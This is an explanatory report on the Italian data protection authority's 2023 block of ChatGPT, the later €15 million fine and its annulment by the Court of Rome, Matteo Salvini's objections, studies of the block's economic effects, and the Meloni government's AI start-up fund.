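# The Meloni government's response to Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT

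## What the Garante ordered and how the case ended

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the next day and restored it four weeks later, on 28 April. Giorgia Meloni's coalition government, in office since October 2022, had not issued the order and had no power to reverse it, but Matteo Salvini, one of its deputy prime ministers, publicly attacked the decision.

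### Who the Garante is

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Italy's Privacy Code names it as the supervisory authority that the GDPR requires each member state to have. According to the Italian parliament, the Chamber of Deputies elects two of the four members who run it and the Senate elects the other two, with no nominations from the cabinet. Members serve a single seven-year term and choose a president and a vice-president from among themselves.

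The board that dealt with ChatGPT consisted of Pasquale Stanzione as president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni as vice-president, Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. It was appointed before Meloni's government took office. Becchi (2026), in *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, dates the appointment to July 2020, more than a year after the previous board's term had run out.

Election by parliament allows party politics to influence who is chosen. *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy*, a proposal for reforming the authority, traces the procedure to old political compromises and argues that it requires unusually strong guarantees of transparency. Parliament can also leave a seat empty. Scorza resigned in January 2026, and on 2 July Stanzione was still urging the two chambers to elect a successor, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*.

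Once in office, though, the Garante's members answer to no minister. Article 52 of the GDPR requires each authority to act with complete independence and forbids its members to take instructions from anyone. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced that principle against governments, ruling against Germany in 2010 for putting data protection authorities under state supervision and against Hungary in 2014 for ending its data protection commissioner's term early. A company that objects to an order can go to an ordinary court within 30 days, or within 60 if it is based abroad, as the Garante noted in its second order to OpenAI, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). A minister can criticise an order, and a government can propose changes to the national rules within the limits of EU law, but neither can suspend or cancel the order.

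### The order of 30 March 2023

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names and e-mail addresses of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, along with the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. OpenAI later told the Garante that it had traced the bug to an open-source software library, fixed it the same day, and written to everyone whose data might have leaked, including 440 people in Italy. The Garante, which had learned of the breach from the press, recorded these details in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed its inquiry.

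The breach prompted the inquiry, but the order, no. 112 of 2023, rested on wider objections to how ChatGPT handled data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four of them. OpenAI did not properly inform the people whose data it collected. It had no valid legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models; the GDPR requires one of six, such as consent, a contract with the person, or the company's own "legitimate interest". ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false, which made the processing inaccurate. And OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 or over, but it did not check users' ages, so younger children could receive answers unsuited to them.

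On the first point, the Garante later explained that OpenAI did have a privacy policy, last updated on 14 March 2023, but it was only in English, and the sign-up process did not show it before a new user had entered personal data. The policy also covered only users, so it gave no information to people who had never opened ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had gathered from the web for training.

The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows an authority to limit or ban data processing, temporarily or permanently. It imposed a provisional limitation, an urgent order to stop certain processing during an inquiry. The order covered all processing of the data of people in Italy that OpenAI carried out through ChatGPT. It took effect as soon as the company received it and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response.

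Stanzione signed the order alone, under a rule that lets the president act when there is no time to convene the board. The board ratified it on 8 April. In a message of 2 April, which Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list about internet policy, the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain why the matter was urgent. His objection had merit, because OpenAI had repaired the bug ten days before the order, and the Garante's other objections concerned practices in place since ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022.

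The Garante limited the processing of data, but news reports treated the order as a ban on the product. AGI, for example, announced a "stop" to ChatGPT in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI itself then blocked access from Italy. It had little choice, since running an account and answering a prompt both involve the user's personal data. Blocking access addressed only part of the Garante's concern, because it did nothing about the data on Italians that had already been used in training.

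Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion when he announced the withdrawal on Twitter. He wrote that the company would "defer to the Italian government", although it believed it was following privacy law. The order had come from the Garante, and no minister had signed, requested or approved it.

### The conditions of 11 April and the return of the service

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, whose board spoke with the company's executives by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April, OpenAI promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the order. The board replied on 11 April with order no. 114, which set nine conditions. The limitation would lapse on the day OpenAI met the first seven, but the Garante reserved the right to intervene again if the company carried them out badly.

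| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it processes their data for training | 30 April 2023 | Published a notice on training in its privacy policy and help centre |
| Give non-users a tool to object to the use of their data | 30 April | Put up an online form through which European users could object or ask for deletion |
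| Give people a tool to correct false statements about them or, where correction is technically impossible, to have the data deleted | 30 April | Took requests by e-mail or through the same form, while it went on studying how to make corrections |
| Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their first return | 30 April | Placed links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
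| Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users object to training on their data, if it chose legitimate interest | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Add an age gate that screens out minors by the age they declare | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and refused under-13s; users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm a parent's consent |
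| Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May, with the system starting by 30 September | Listed options on 31 May and chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought newspaper space, without prior agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante announced ChatGPT's return the same day. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) gives the same date for the return. The chatbot was the same, with new notices, forms and an age question added. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model or remove data from one.

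The Garante also accepted less than it had asked for. Its press notice *ChatGPT* (2023) had said that new users in Italy would have to declare that they were over 18, but OpenAI let in anyone aged 13 or older who claimed to have a parent's permission, and nobody checked the claim. Even so, OpenAI made real changes within a month. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is sceptical about much of the later enforcement but calls the order's immediate practical effect considerable. It notes that OpenAI made the changes under pressure from a regulator, not because of a fine.

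The last condition, a public campaign, led to a dispute. OpenAI's campaign consisted mainly of an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica* and paid space in that newspaper and *La Stampa*. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly that the company had agreed none of this in advance. OpenAI then proposed messages on radio and television. In June the Garante judged the plans too weak to reach the intended audience, and the dispute later led to one of the charges against the company.

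### The fine of 2024

The Garante continued its inquiry after the service returned, and on 26 January 2024 it notified OpenAI of the charges. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis for training before training began, had not informed people adequately, had lacked age checks, and had not carried out the campaign required by the April order. The Garante did not fine OpenAI for inaccuracy, one of its four original objections.

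Much of the argument over the legal basis was about when OpenAI had to establish one. OpenAI said it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected a mass consumer product, so the GDPR applied only once people in the EU took up the service. Its lawyers began documenting its legitimate interest on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante answered that a company must settle on a legal basis before it starts processing personal data, and that OpenAI had produced no evidence that it had done so before the launch in November 2022.

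On the breach, OpenAI pointed out that it had notified the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, and had assumed in good faith that the notification would reach the Garante. The Garante held that this was not enough because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at that point and so had to notify the Garante directly. The question of whether OpenAI had an EU establishment, and from what date, later decided the whole case.

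### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision entirely. The reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Judge Damiana Colla upheld the first ground, that the Garante lacked competence, and did not examine the other nine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

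That first ground concerned the one-stop-shop, the GDPR's rule for companies that process data across several member states. Such a company's lead authority is the one in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment, and the other authorities work through it. If a company has no EU establishment, it has no lead authority, and each national authority can act against it on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated a subsidiary in Ireland on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's first order, but the Irish Data Protection Commission did not confirm until 15 February 2024 that it recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment. The Garante had begun sanction proceedings three weeks before that confirmation and issued its decision more than eight months after it.

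The judge accepted that the Garante had opened those proceedings lawfully in January 2024. The parties disagreed about how the Irish recognition affected a case already under way. The GDPR has no explicit rule on this, so she turned to a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate their work. She treated the opinion as an authoritative guide, though it is not binding law. Under the opinion, competence can move until an authority adopts a final decision, and when a company gains its first EU establishment, any pending case passes to the authority there. The Garante had not yet adopted a final decision on 15 February 2024, so it should have sent the file to Dublin.

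The Garante had forwarded to Ireland the infringements it regarded as continuing and kept those it regarded as over before 15 February 2024. To justify dividing the case, it cited a passage in which the Board wrote that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that a court has to settle which authority is competent before it looks at the merits, but the Garante's approach would require the court to examine each infringement in order to decide competence. Several authorities might then each hold part of one case, as had happened here.

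The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of the infringements should apply. The judge rejected this because only the facts had changed, not the law. She noted that other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland. The GDPR lets a national authority act on purely local matters, take urgent provisional measures, and handle cases that the lead authority declines, but she found that none of these exceptions applied.

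The judgment concerns only the decision of November 2024. OpenAI had not asked the court to annul the order of March 2023, which the Garante issued almost eleven months before the Irish recognition, so the judgment is not evidence that the block was unlawful. It does not vindicate the Garante either, because it leaves undecided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it informed people properly, whether it should have checked ages and whether the €15 million fine was fair. The judge left each side to bear its own legal costs, partly because the questions were new.

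Lawyers disagree about what happens to those questions now. ADVANT Nctm, an Italian law firm, presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish authority will take them up, so that the file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment, and that the court never explained how Ireland could acquire competence over conduct that had ended before any Irish establishment existed. The clearest example is the failure to notify the breach, because the 72-hour deadline passed before OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary. If they are right, the ruling took the case away from the Garante without giving it to another authority, and a company could escape pending fines across the EU by opening an office in time.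 The Board's opinion provides for pending cases to move, which suggests that the receiving authority can continue them, but it does not clearly say whether this applies to conduct that has already ended. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

The Avvocatura Generale dello Stato, the Italian state's legal office, defended the Garante in court. The law assigns it that task, so its involvement is not evidence that Meloni's ministers supported the fine.

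The Garante could still have appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such disputes. Cross-Border Data Forum reported that in March 2026 the Garante said it could not assess an appeal until it had seen the reasons for the ruling. In June, PPC Land described an appeal as still possible. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the Garante had filed one.

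## Salvini's objection that the block was disproportionate

Matteo Salvini was deputy prime minister, minister of infrastructure and transport, and leader of the League, a right-wing party in Meloni's coalition. His portfolio did not include data protection or digital policy. He criticised the Garante twice in the first week of the block, on social media on 2 April 2023 and at the Foreign Press Association in Rome on 4 April.

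In his Sunday Instagram post, Salvini called the decision "disproportionate" and wrote that "privacy issues concern practically all online services", according to iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*. He said the block could harm business and innovation, and he hoped for a rapid solution. He argued that regulators and legislators should control new technology through international cooperation but could not block it. According to the same report, he also called the Garante's move "hypocritical". Wanted in Rome, an English-language news site, quotes his Twitter version as "We must not be hypocrites", which is more a general appeal than an accusation against the Garante.

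On the Tuesday, Salvini described ChatGPT as a work tool for young people, companies and start-ups, and said that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it. He added that if only one of the 27 EU countries had made this choice, either the other 26 were "distracted, tolerant and uninterested" or there had been "too much zeal". Al-Sibai quoted these remarks in *Italy's Deputy Prime Minister Furious His Regulators Banned ChatGPT*, an article for the news site Futurism. Salvini did not propose in either statement, as reported in the press, that the government overrule the Garante.

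### What proportionality means in law

"Disproportionate" ordinarily means excessive, but EU law also has a test of proportionality. A measure that restricts people's rights or freedoms passes if it is suitable for achieving a legitimate aim, if no milder measure would achieve that aim equally well, and if its burden is not excessive in relation to the aim. The GDPR applies the same idea to data protection authorities in Recital 129, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the regulation. The recital calls for every measure to be "appropriate, necessary and proportionate" and to avoid excessive inconvenience for the people concerned. In this case the Garante had to weigh the protection of personal data against other interests. *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, a legal article that discusses the March order, includes freedom of expression and freedom of enterprise among them.

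No court has applied the proportionality test to the March order, which OpenAI never challenged. Salvini did not make a legal argument, but four of his claims are relevant to the test. He said that nearly every online service has privacy problems, that no other EU country had acted, that rules should come from cooperation, and that the block would hurt Italian business.

### Privacy problems at other services

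Salvini's comparison with other online services blurs the difference between raising privacy issues and breaking the law. In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, the jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) pointed out that the Garante had accused OpenAI of specific failings. The same failings at other companies would not excuse OpenAI. Article 57 of the GDPR makes enforcement one of an authority's duties, so the Garante could not decline to enforce the law just because breaches were common.

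The Garante had good reason to investigate ChatGPT, but the GDPR did not oblige it to stop the processing. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case from the German state of Hesse, that an authority need not use its corrective powers against every breach it finds.

The Garante's earlier treatment of TikTok weakens Salvini's complaint. Il Foglio (2023) recalled that the regulator had imposed a similar measure on TikTok in early 2021 and lifted it only after the company promised stronger age checks. TikTok had also agreed to consider using AI to identify children under 13.

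### One country out of 27

Italy was acting alone when Salvini spoke, but regulators elsewhere in Europe were already paying attention. Reuters' *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators* (3 April 2023) reported that the French and Irish authorities had contacted the Garante to learn the basis for its order. The Irish authority said it would coordinate with its counterparts across the EU. Germany's data protection commissioner told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Germany could also block ChatGPT. Spain's authority had received no complaints but did not rule out an investigation, while Sweden's had no plans for a ban and had not contacted the Garante.

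By mid-April the Spanish data protection authority had opened a preliminary investigation and its French counterpart was examining complaints. German state authorities sent OpenAI lists of questions later that month. On 13 April, after discussing the Italian order, the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT so that national authorities could exchange information about possible enforcement. The task force published its preliminary views in May 2024, including that a company could not cite technical impossibility to excuse failing to comply with the GDPR.

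"Distracted, tolerant and uninterested" was therefore a poor description of the other 26 countries. Yet none of their authorities ordered a halt like Italy's, and a German government spokesman said a ban would not be necessary. Authorities with the same law and similar powers chose to ask questions first, which gives Salvini's charge of "too much zeal" some support.

That support is limited. After the Garante acted, OpenAI promised changes, some of which benefited people across Europe, so other authorities had less reason to order a halt of their own.

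A writer in the University of Verona's Univrmagazine reversed Salvini's argument, saying that the Garante had simply applied the GDPR and that the puzzle was why other countries had not yet followed. This fairly answers the suggestion that Italy had invented a special rule for ChatGPT. It does not show that an immediate halt was the right remedy, since the GDPR also offers milder ones, including warnings, reprimands and orders to comply by a deadline.

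### Cooperation instead of a block

Some lawyers shared Salvini's wish for more coordination. Pollicino and De Gregorio, in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, argued that Europe's approach could fragment if national authorities went in different directions. They also doubted that the order was proportionate, because the Garante had not explained how it took account of other interests, such as users' freedom to access ChatGPT. They thought a preliminary exchange with OpenAI could have avoided the ban. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, an academic article on the Italian case, argues more broadly that regulators failed to recognise what is distinctive about generative AI and so produced a flawed intervention.

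The GDPR was already a product of the cooperation between regulators and legislators that Salvini called for. EU lawmakers had agreed it in 2016, and it already applied to OpenAI. They did not adopt the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, until 2024, so waiting for it would have left the existing law unenforced in the meantime. OpenAI also did not yet have a lead authority to which the Garante could have passed the case.

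A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Garante had wanted to start a dialogue with OpenAI, not to ban its product. If that was the aim, the order worked quickly, since within two weeks the Garante had met OpenAI and set conditions for lifting the limitation.

This sequence also shows the order's main weakness, which is that the Garante could have sent OpenAI a similar list on 30 March, with a short deadline and the threat of a halt if the company refused. Italians could then have kept using ChatGPT while OpenAI wrote its notices and built its forms. OpenAI might have moved more slowly without a halt, but the Garante did not argue this in the order. Salvini never put his objection in these terms, but the hardest question for the Garante's defenders is whether a milder measure would have been enough.

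### The harm to business

Stanzione, the Garante's president, answered the economic objection on principle, saying that sacrificing rights and freedoms in the name of the market was incompatible with Italy's constitution. *ChatGPT Vs Italy*, a commentary from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, called this overly simplistic and warned that the ban set a dangerous precedent for investors. Proportionality requires some attention to the harm on both sides, so the size of the economic harm matters.

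Economists have tried to measure the block's effects. Because it came suddenly and affected only one country, they could compare changes in Italy with changes in similar countries over the same days or weeks. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere at once, such as the end of a business quarter.

The best-known result is out of date. It comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a study of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The paper reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. That figure covered only "releases", finished versions of software that others can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The total number of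 actions those users took on GitHub did not change significantly.

In June 2024, the two economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and reached a different conclusion. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of how Italians use chatbots, still cites the 2023 version as evidence of a significant drop in coding productivity. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a second large study of GitHub, did find a drop, but a much smaller one.

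| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 36,000 GitHub users | 88,022 GitHub users |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the block and four during it | Eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after it |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work on a given day | How many projects, code changes and proposed changes a user made each week |
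| Effect on all users | No significant change in overall output | Fall of 6.4% |
| Effect on less experienced users | Chance of productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, against an average of 23% | Output fell by 15.2% |

The two teams disagree most sharply about less experienced programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that these programmers did more work during the block, and that project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not easily spot, and they cite research in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. More experienced users did slightly worse during the block, becoming less likely to close "issues", the reports of bugs and other tasks on a project. Bonabi and colleagues found instead that beginners were the only group whose output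 fell significantly.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the other study's short window, but that can explain only part of it. They estimate that output had already fallen by about 8% in the first week of the block, which includes the days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined. The two teams also defined inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later, about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter of accounts, so a programmer with five years on GitHub could be "less experienced" in one study and not in the other. The disagreement remains unresolved, so the evidence supports at most a modest loss of output among programmers.

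Both studies probably understate what a complete loss of ChatGPT would have done, because many Italians got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking only at the first week, on the assumption that few people were using VPNs yet. That assumption is doubtful, because the searches jumped within days of the block.

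Evidence from the stock market is harder to interpret. The working paper *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated how far different companies' work lent itself to ChatGPT. During the block, the shares of more exposed Italian companies performed about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones, in an analysis that also compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and newer companies suffered more, which fits Salvini's concern for start-ups.

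However, the 9% is a gap between two groups of companies. The same economists found no significant change in the Italian stock market as a whole. They also saw no notable recovery in the exposed companies' shares in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggested that investors still feared further regulation. If the estimate is right, that fear is a more plausible cause than the loss of the chatbot, since a month without it could hardly cut a company's value by 9%.

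The version published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses instead on comparing financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The analysts in Italy used AI less during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market. The abstract no longer mentions the 9% result, which is best treated as preliminary.

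These studies support Salvini's claim that people were using ChatGPT for work and that losing it caused some disruption. They cannot test his larger warning that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe, because the block ended after four weeks and a lasting gap would come from years of lower investment, slower learning or lost companies. The GitHub data also cover only public projects, not the private code that most firms write. Salvini did not know on 4 April how long the block would continue, and his warning would have been more serious if the block had lasted a year. The measured harms were short-lived or uncertain, and too small to show by themselves that the order was disproportionate.

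### Opinion on social media

Many Italians who discussed the block online shared Salvini's view. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, collected 15,005 posts in Italian published on Twitter (now X) between 24 March and 4 May 2023. Each contained "ChatGPT" and at least one related keyword, such as "privacy", "VPN" or a form of the word for "block". A language model classified the tone of each post. In the week before the block, 34% of posts were negative, compared with 61% during it and 36% in the week after.

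Tone is a rough guide to opinion, because a post that attacked OpenAI for misusing data could also count as negative. The researchers therefore also read a random sample of 750 posts. Only 152 contained an argument about the Garante's action, 100 against it and 52 in favour. Some of the critics' arguments closely matched Salvini's. In 22 posts, users said that other companies had long since compromised their data, so singling out ChatGPT was pointless or unfair. Another 22 complained that Italy was holding back technology or lagging behind other countries, and 12 worried about businesses. The most common criticism, in 25 posts, was that the ban was authoritarian, which Salvini had not argued in his two statements.

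These numbers cover only people who chose to post about ChatGPT on one platform, many of whom were probably users annoyed at losing it, so they do not show what Italians in general thought. Even within the sample, the most common single argument was a concern for privacy and security, which the researchers counted as support for the Garante in 28 posts. That category also included people who feared the block would push users towards insecure VPNs, which could just as easily be an argument against the block.

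## What Butti, Meloni and other members of the government said and did

Salvini was a deputy prime minister when he attacked the Garante, but his attack did not by itself commit the government. Article 95 of Italy's constitution makes the prime minister responsible for general policy and ministers jointly responsible for cabinet decisions. Under Law 400 of 1988, which governs how the cabinet works, ministers should also agree public statements with the prime minister when these go beyond their portfolios and could commit the whole government.

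The government would normally state its position through a cabinet decision or a statement by the prime minister or the member of the government responsible for the subject, such as a reply to a question in parliament. Salvini's remarks were none of these. He led the League, so they are good evidence of that party's line, but they did not bind Meloni's party, Fratelli d'Italia (Brothers of Italy), or the third main coalition party, Forza Italia. The Garante declined to comment on his Instagram post, according to iTnews Asia. No other member of the government is known to have publicly backed or contradicted him during the block.

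Some foreign coverage nevertheless presented the block as government policy. In *Italy wages war on progress with nationalist bans on lab-made meat*, a column for the London newspaper City AM, Siniscalco listed ChatGPT among the things Italy's government was banning, though she acknowledged further down that the privacy regulator, not Meloni, had made the decision. By contrast, the cabinet itself approved a bill to ban lab-grown meat on 28 March 2023, two days before the Garante's order, and the agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, publicly defended the ban as a matter of health and "food sovereignty".

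### Alessio Butti

Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation in the prime minister's office, was the person best placed to speak for the government on ChatGPT. An undersecretary ranks below a minister and has no vote in cabinet, but Meloni had not appointed a minister for innovation, so Butti ran the Department for Digital Transformation, which handles the government's digital policy.

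Butti belonged to Meloni's party, Fratelli d'Italia, and had been its lead on telecommunications before he took office. In a speech the party published, he told the Chamber of Deputies that a national cybersecurity agency was overdue but entirely appropriate, though he objected to creating it by decree because this left parliament less room to examine the plan. *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*, a commentary in the Catholic online newspaper La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, calls him the prime minister's trusted man and the centre of her party's strategy on AI. According to the commentary, the party sees AI as a question of technological sovereignty as well as innovation.

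No statement by Butti on the block has been found from the four weeks it lasted, though he may have made one at an event or in an interview that is now hard to find. If he did stay silent, he could have agreed with the Garante, disagreed but respected its independence, or preferred to wait for OpenAI's response.

Silence was also common outside the government. Terzogiornale, a left-wing online publication, ran a commentary during the block that supported the Garante and attacked Salvini for siding with ChatGPT's owners. It complained that the left had said nothing, including the Democratic Party, the main opposition party, and the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union. It said doctors, lawyers and journalists had ignored the subject too. If opposition politicians and unions also didn't comment on the block, the ministers' silence is even weaker evidence of what they thought.

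The wider public had not followed the story closely either. In May 2023 the polling company Ipsos surveyed Italians aged 20 to 45 with a medium or high level of education, a group more likely than most to have noticed. Only 27% definitely knew that the Garante had temporarily stopped ChatGPT, 47% had vaguely heard about it, and 26% did not know, Alberto Mapelli reported in the financial newspaper *Milano Finanza*.

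Opinion in the same survey differed from the mostly hostile posts on Twitter. Some 54% agreed with pausing the development of generative AI until it became safer and more reliable, while 32% thought a pause unnecessary, and 58% wanted stronger privacy protection. Ipsos asked about AI in general, so the answers do not show approval of the block, but they suggest that Salvini's enthusiasm for the technology was not clearly the popular position.

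### Giorgia Meloni and Adolfo Urso

No statement on the block has come to light from Meloni or from Adolfo Urso, who was responsible for industrial policy as minister of enterprises and Made in Italy.

Urso's ministry described its general approach to AI on 16 February 2023, six weeks before the Garante's order, when it answered a question in the lower house's transport and telecommunications committee. The record of the Camera dei deputati (2023) shows that the ministry presented emerging technologies as a way to speed up the development of local areas and markets, and cited Urso's recent evidence to the committee. It also said that Italy had always promoted a "human-centred" approach to AI. As examples of work on the rules, it mentioned the revision of EU law and the negotiations on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU.

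Urso did not indicate in this answer how he would react to the block. Supporters of the Garante could have quoted the passage on human rights, and critics the passage on development.

Meloni's known remarks on AI are also general. At a meeting of the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transition, a group of ministers that coordinates digital policy, she called AI "the greatest intellectual, practical and anthropological challenge of this era", according to Il Globo's *Italy aiming to develop AI champions, says Meloni*. She said the government was setting up a fund for Italian start-ups and that she agreed with Butti on the need for "national champions", Italian companies able to compete worldwide.

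According to an official Italian government note on a meeting of this committee, which Meloni chaired and Urso attended, Butti had received authority to define the government's strategic guidelines on AI and coordinate its work. Butti could therefore speak for the whole government on AI, while Salvini, as transport minister, could not.

### The fund for AI start-ups

On 30 May 2023, a month after ChatGPT returned, Butti announced at an event organised by the publisher Class Editori that the government would create an investment fund for AI start-ups. The government would launch the fund with Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, Italy's state-controlled lender, and aim it at the most innovative companies. Butti said he wanted to make Italian industry more independent and build up the country's own skills and research.

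Press reports put the fund's starting size at €150 million, but the figure probably did not come from Butti's speech. The day after the speech, *ItaliaOggi* described a fund of "at least" that amount without giving a source. Reuters cited an unnamed government source as saying that Italy planned to set aside around €150 million for the launch. The Next Web's *Italy to launch €150M fund for AI startups* (2023) says that Butti gave no specific details of the amount.

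The reports on financing differ as well. *ItaliaOggi* reported from the speech that part of the money would come from CDP and part from an "agency for digital innovation". No Italian agency has exactly that name; the closest is AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy. Fonte mentioned no such agency, but reported that CDP was expected to invest its own resources through CDP Venture Capital, which managed about €3.2 billion. Both accounts could be true, since CDP could have paid its share through that company, but neither *ItaliaOggi* nor Fonte explained how the partners would divide the cost.

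The planned sum was small even compared with other figures discussed at the event. Marco Landi, a former president of Apple who chaired the Italian AI company Questit, told the audience that €500 million would be enough for a group of start-ups led by Questit to create an Italian generative AI. He suggested taking the money from Italy's share of the EU's pandemic recovery funds. Questit stood to benefit from this proposal.

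### Whether Butti linked the fund to the block

None of the reports quotes Butti linking the fund to the block. The closest he came was to say that AI required a balance between human rights and technological development. He did not say whether the March block struck the right balance, so the remark could be a mild defence of the Garante or a mild criticism.

Others at the event did bring up the block. *ItaliaOggi* cited it as a sign of Italy's concern for rights, and Guido Scorza, one of the Garante's four members, defended it. Scorza said the authority was not against AI or innovation but that everyone had to respect personal data protection. He also argued that existing authorities should write the rules for AI, in dialogue with the market but without letting it dictate them.

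Butti is not on record as arguing that losing ChatGPT strengthened the case for an Italian alternative, and he did not need the block to justify the fund. The Next Web presented the fund as part of a Strategic Programme for AI that Italy had adopted in 2021, before Meloni took office. The programme contained 24 policies for 2022 to 2024, including support for start-ups. The block might still have influenced the government, since it cut off a popular tool controlled by one American company.

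Butti said in the same speech that he was assembling a group of Italian experts to update this strategy, which he called a good starting point. He compared Italy with Spain, and with Germany and France, which he said had acted in 2019. He said he wanted to keep up with other countries' industrial policies.

Butti gave a similar account more than two years later, when Astorri interviewed him for *Il Giornale* in October 2025 (*Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*). Asked what Italy's new AI law would change, he replied that the government had started work before the EU's AI Act reached its "trilogue", the final negotiations between the EU's institutions, which began in June 2023. He added that much of the expert committee's work had gone into the Italian bill. He did not mention ChatGPT or the Garante. His answer is a politician's summary after the event, so it cannot rule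 out that the block gave the work some urgency, but the main evidence for a link remains that the announcement came soon after the block.

On 1 June 2023, two days after Butti's speech, the Senate's education and research committee held a hearing in an inquiry that covered ChatGPT. A witness grouped most of the difficulties with such systems under "digital ethics" (Senato della Repubblica, 2023). This was a parliamentary inquiry, so it is not evidence of a government position on the block either.

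### What became of the fund

By March 2024 the government was promising much more money. On 12 March, Meloni announced a fund with an initial €1 billion, backed by CDP Venture Capital. The firm's chief executive, Agostino Scornajenchi, said it could raise a further €2 billion from private investors. Cyprus Mail's *Italy to set up AI fund of 1 billion euros, PM says* (2024) quotes Meloni as saying "there can and must be an Italian way to artificial intelligence". She was addressing a conference that Butti's department had organised with AgID. In the Italian Government's *President Meloni's video message to the event 'L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia'* (2024), she thanked Butti for the initiative and called AI the greatest revolution of our time.

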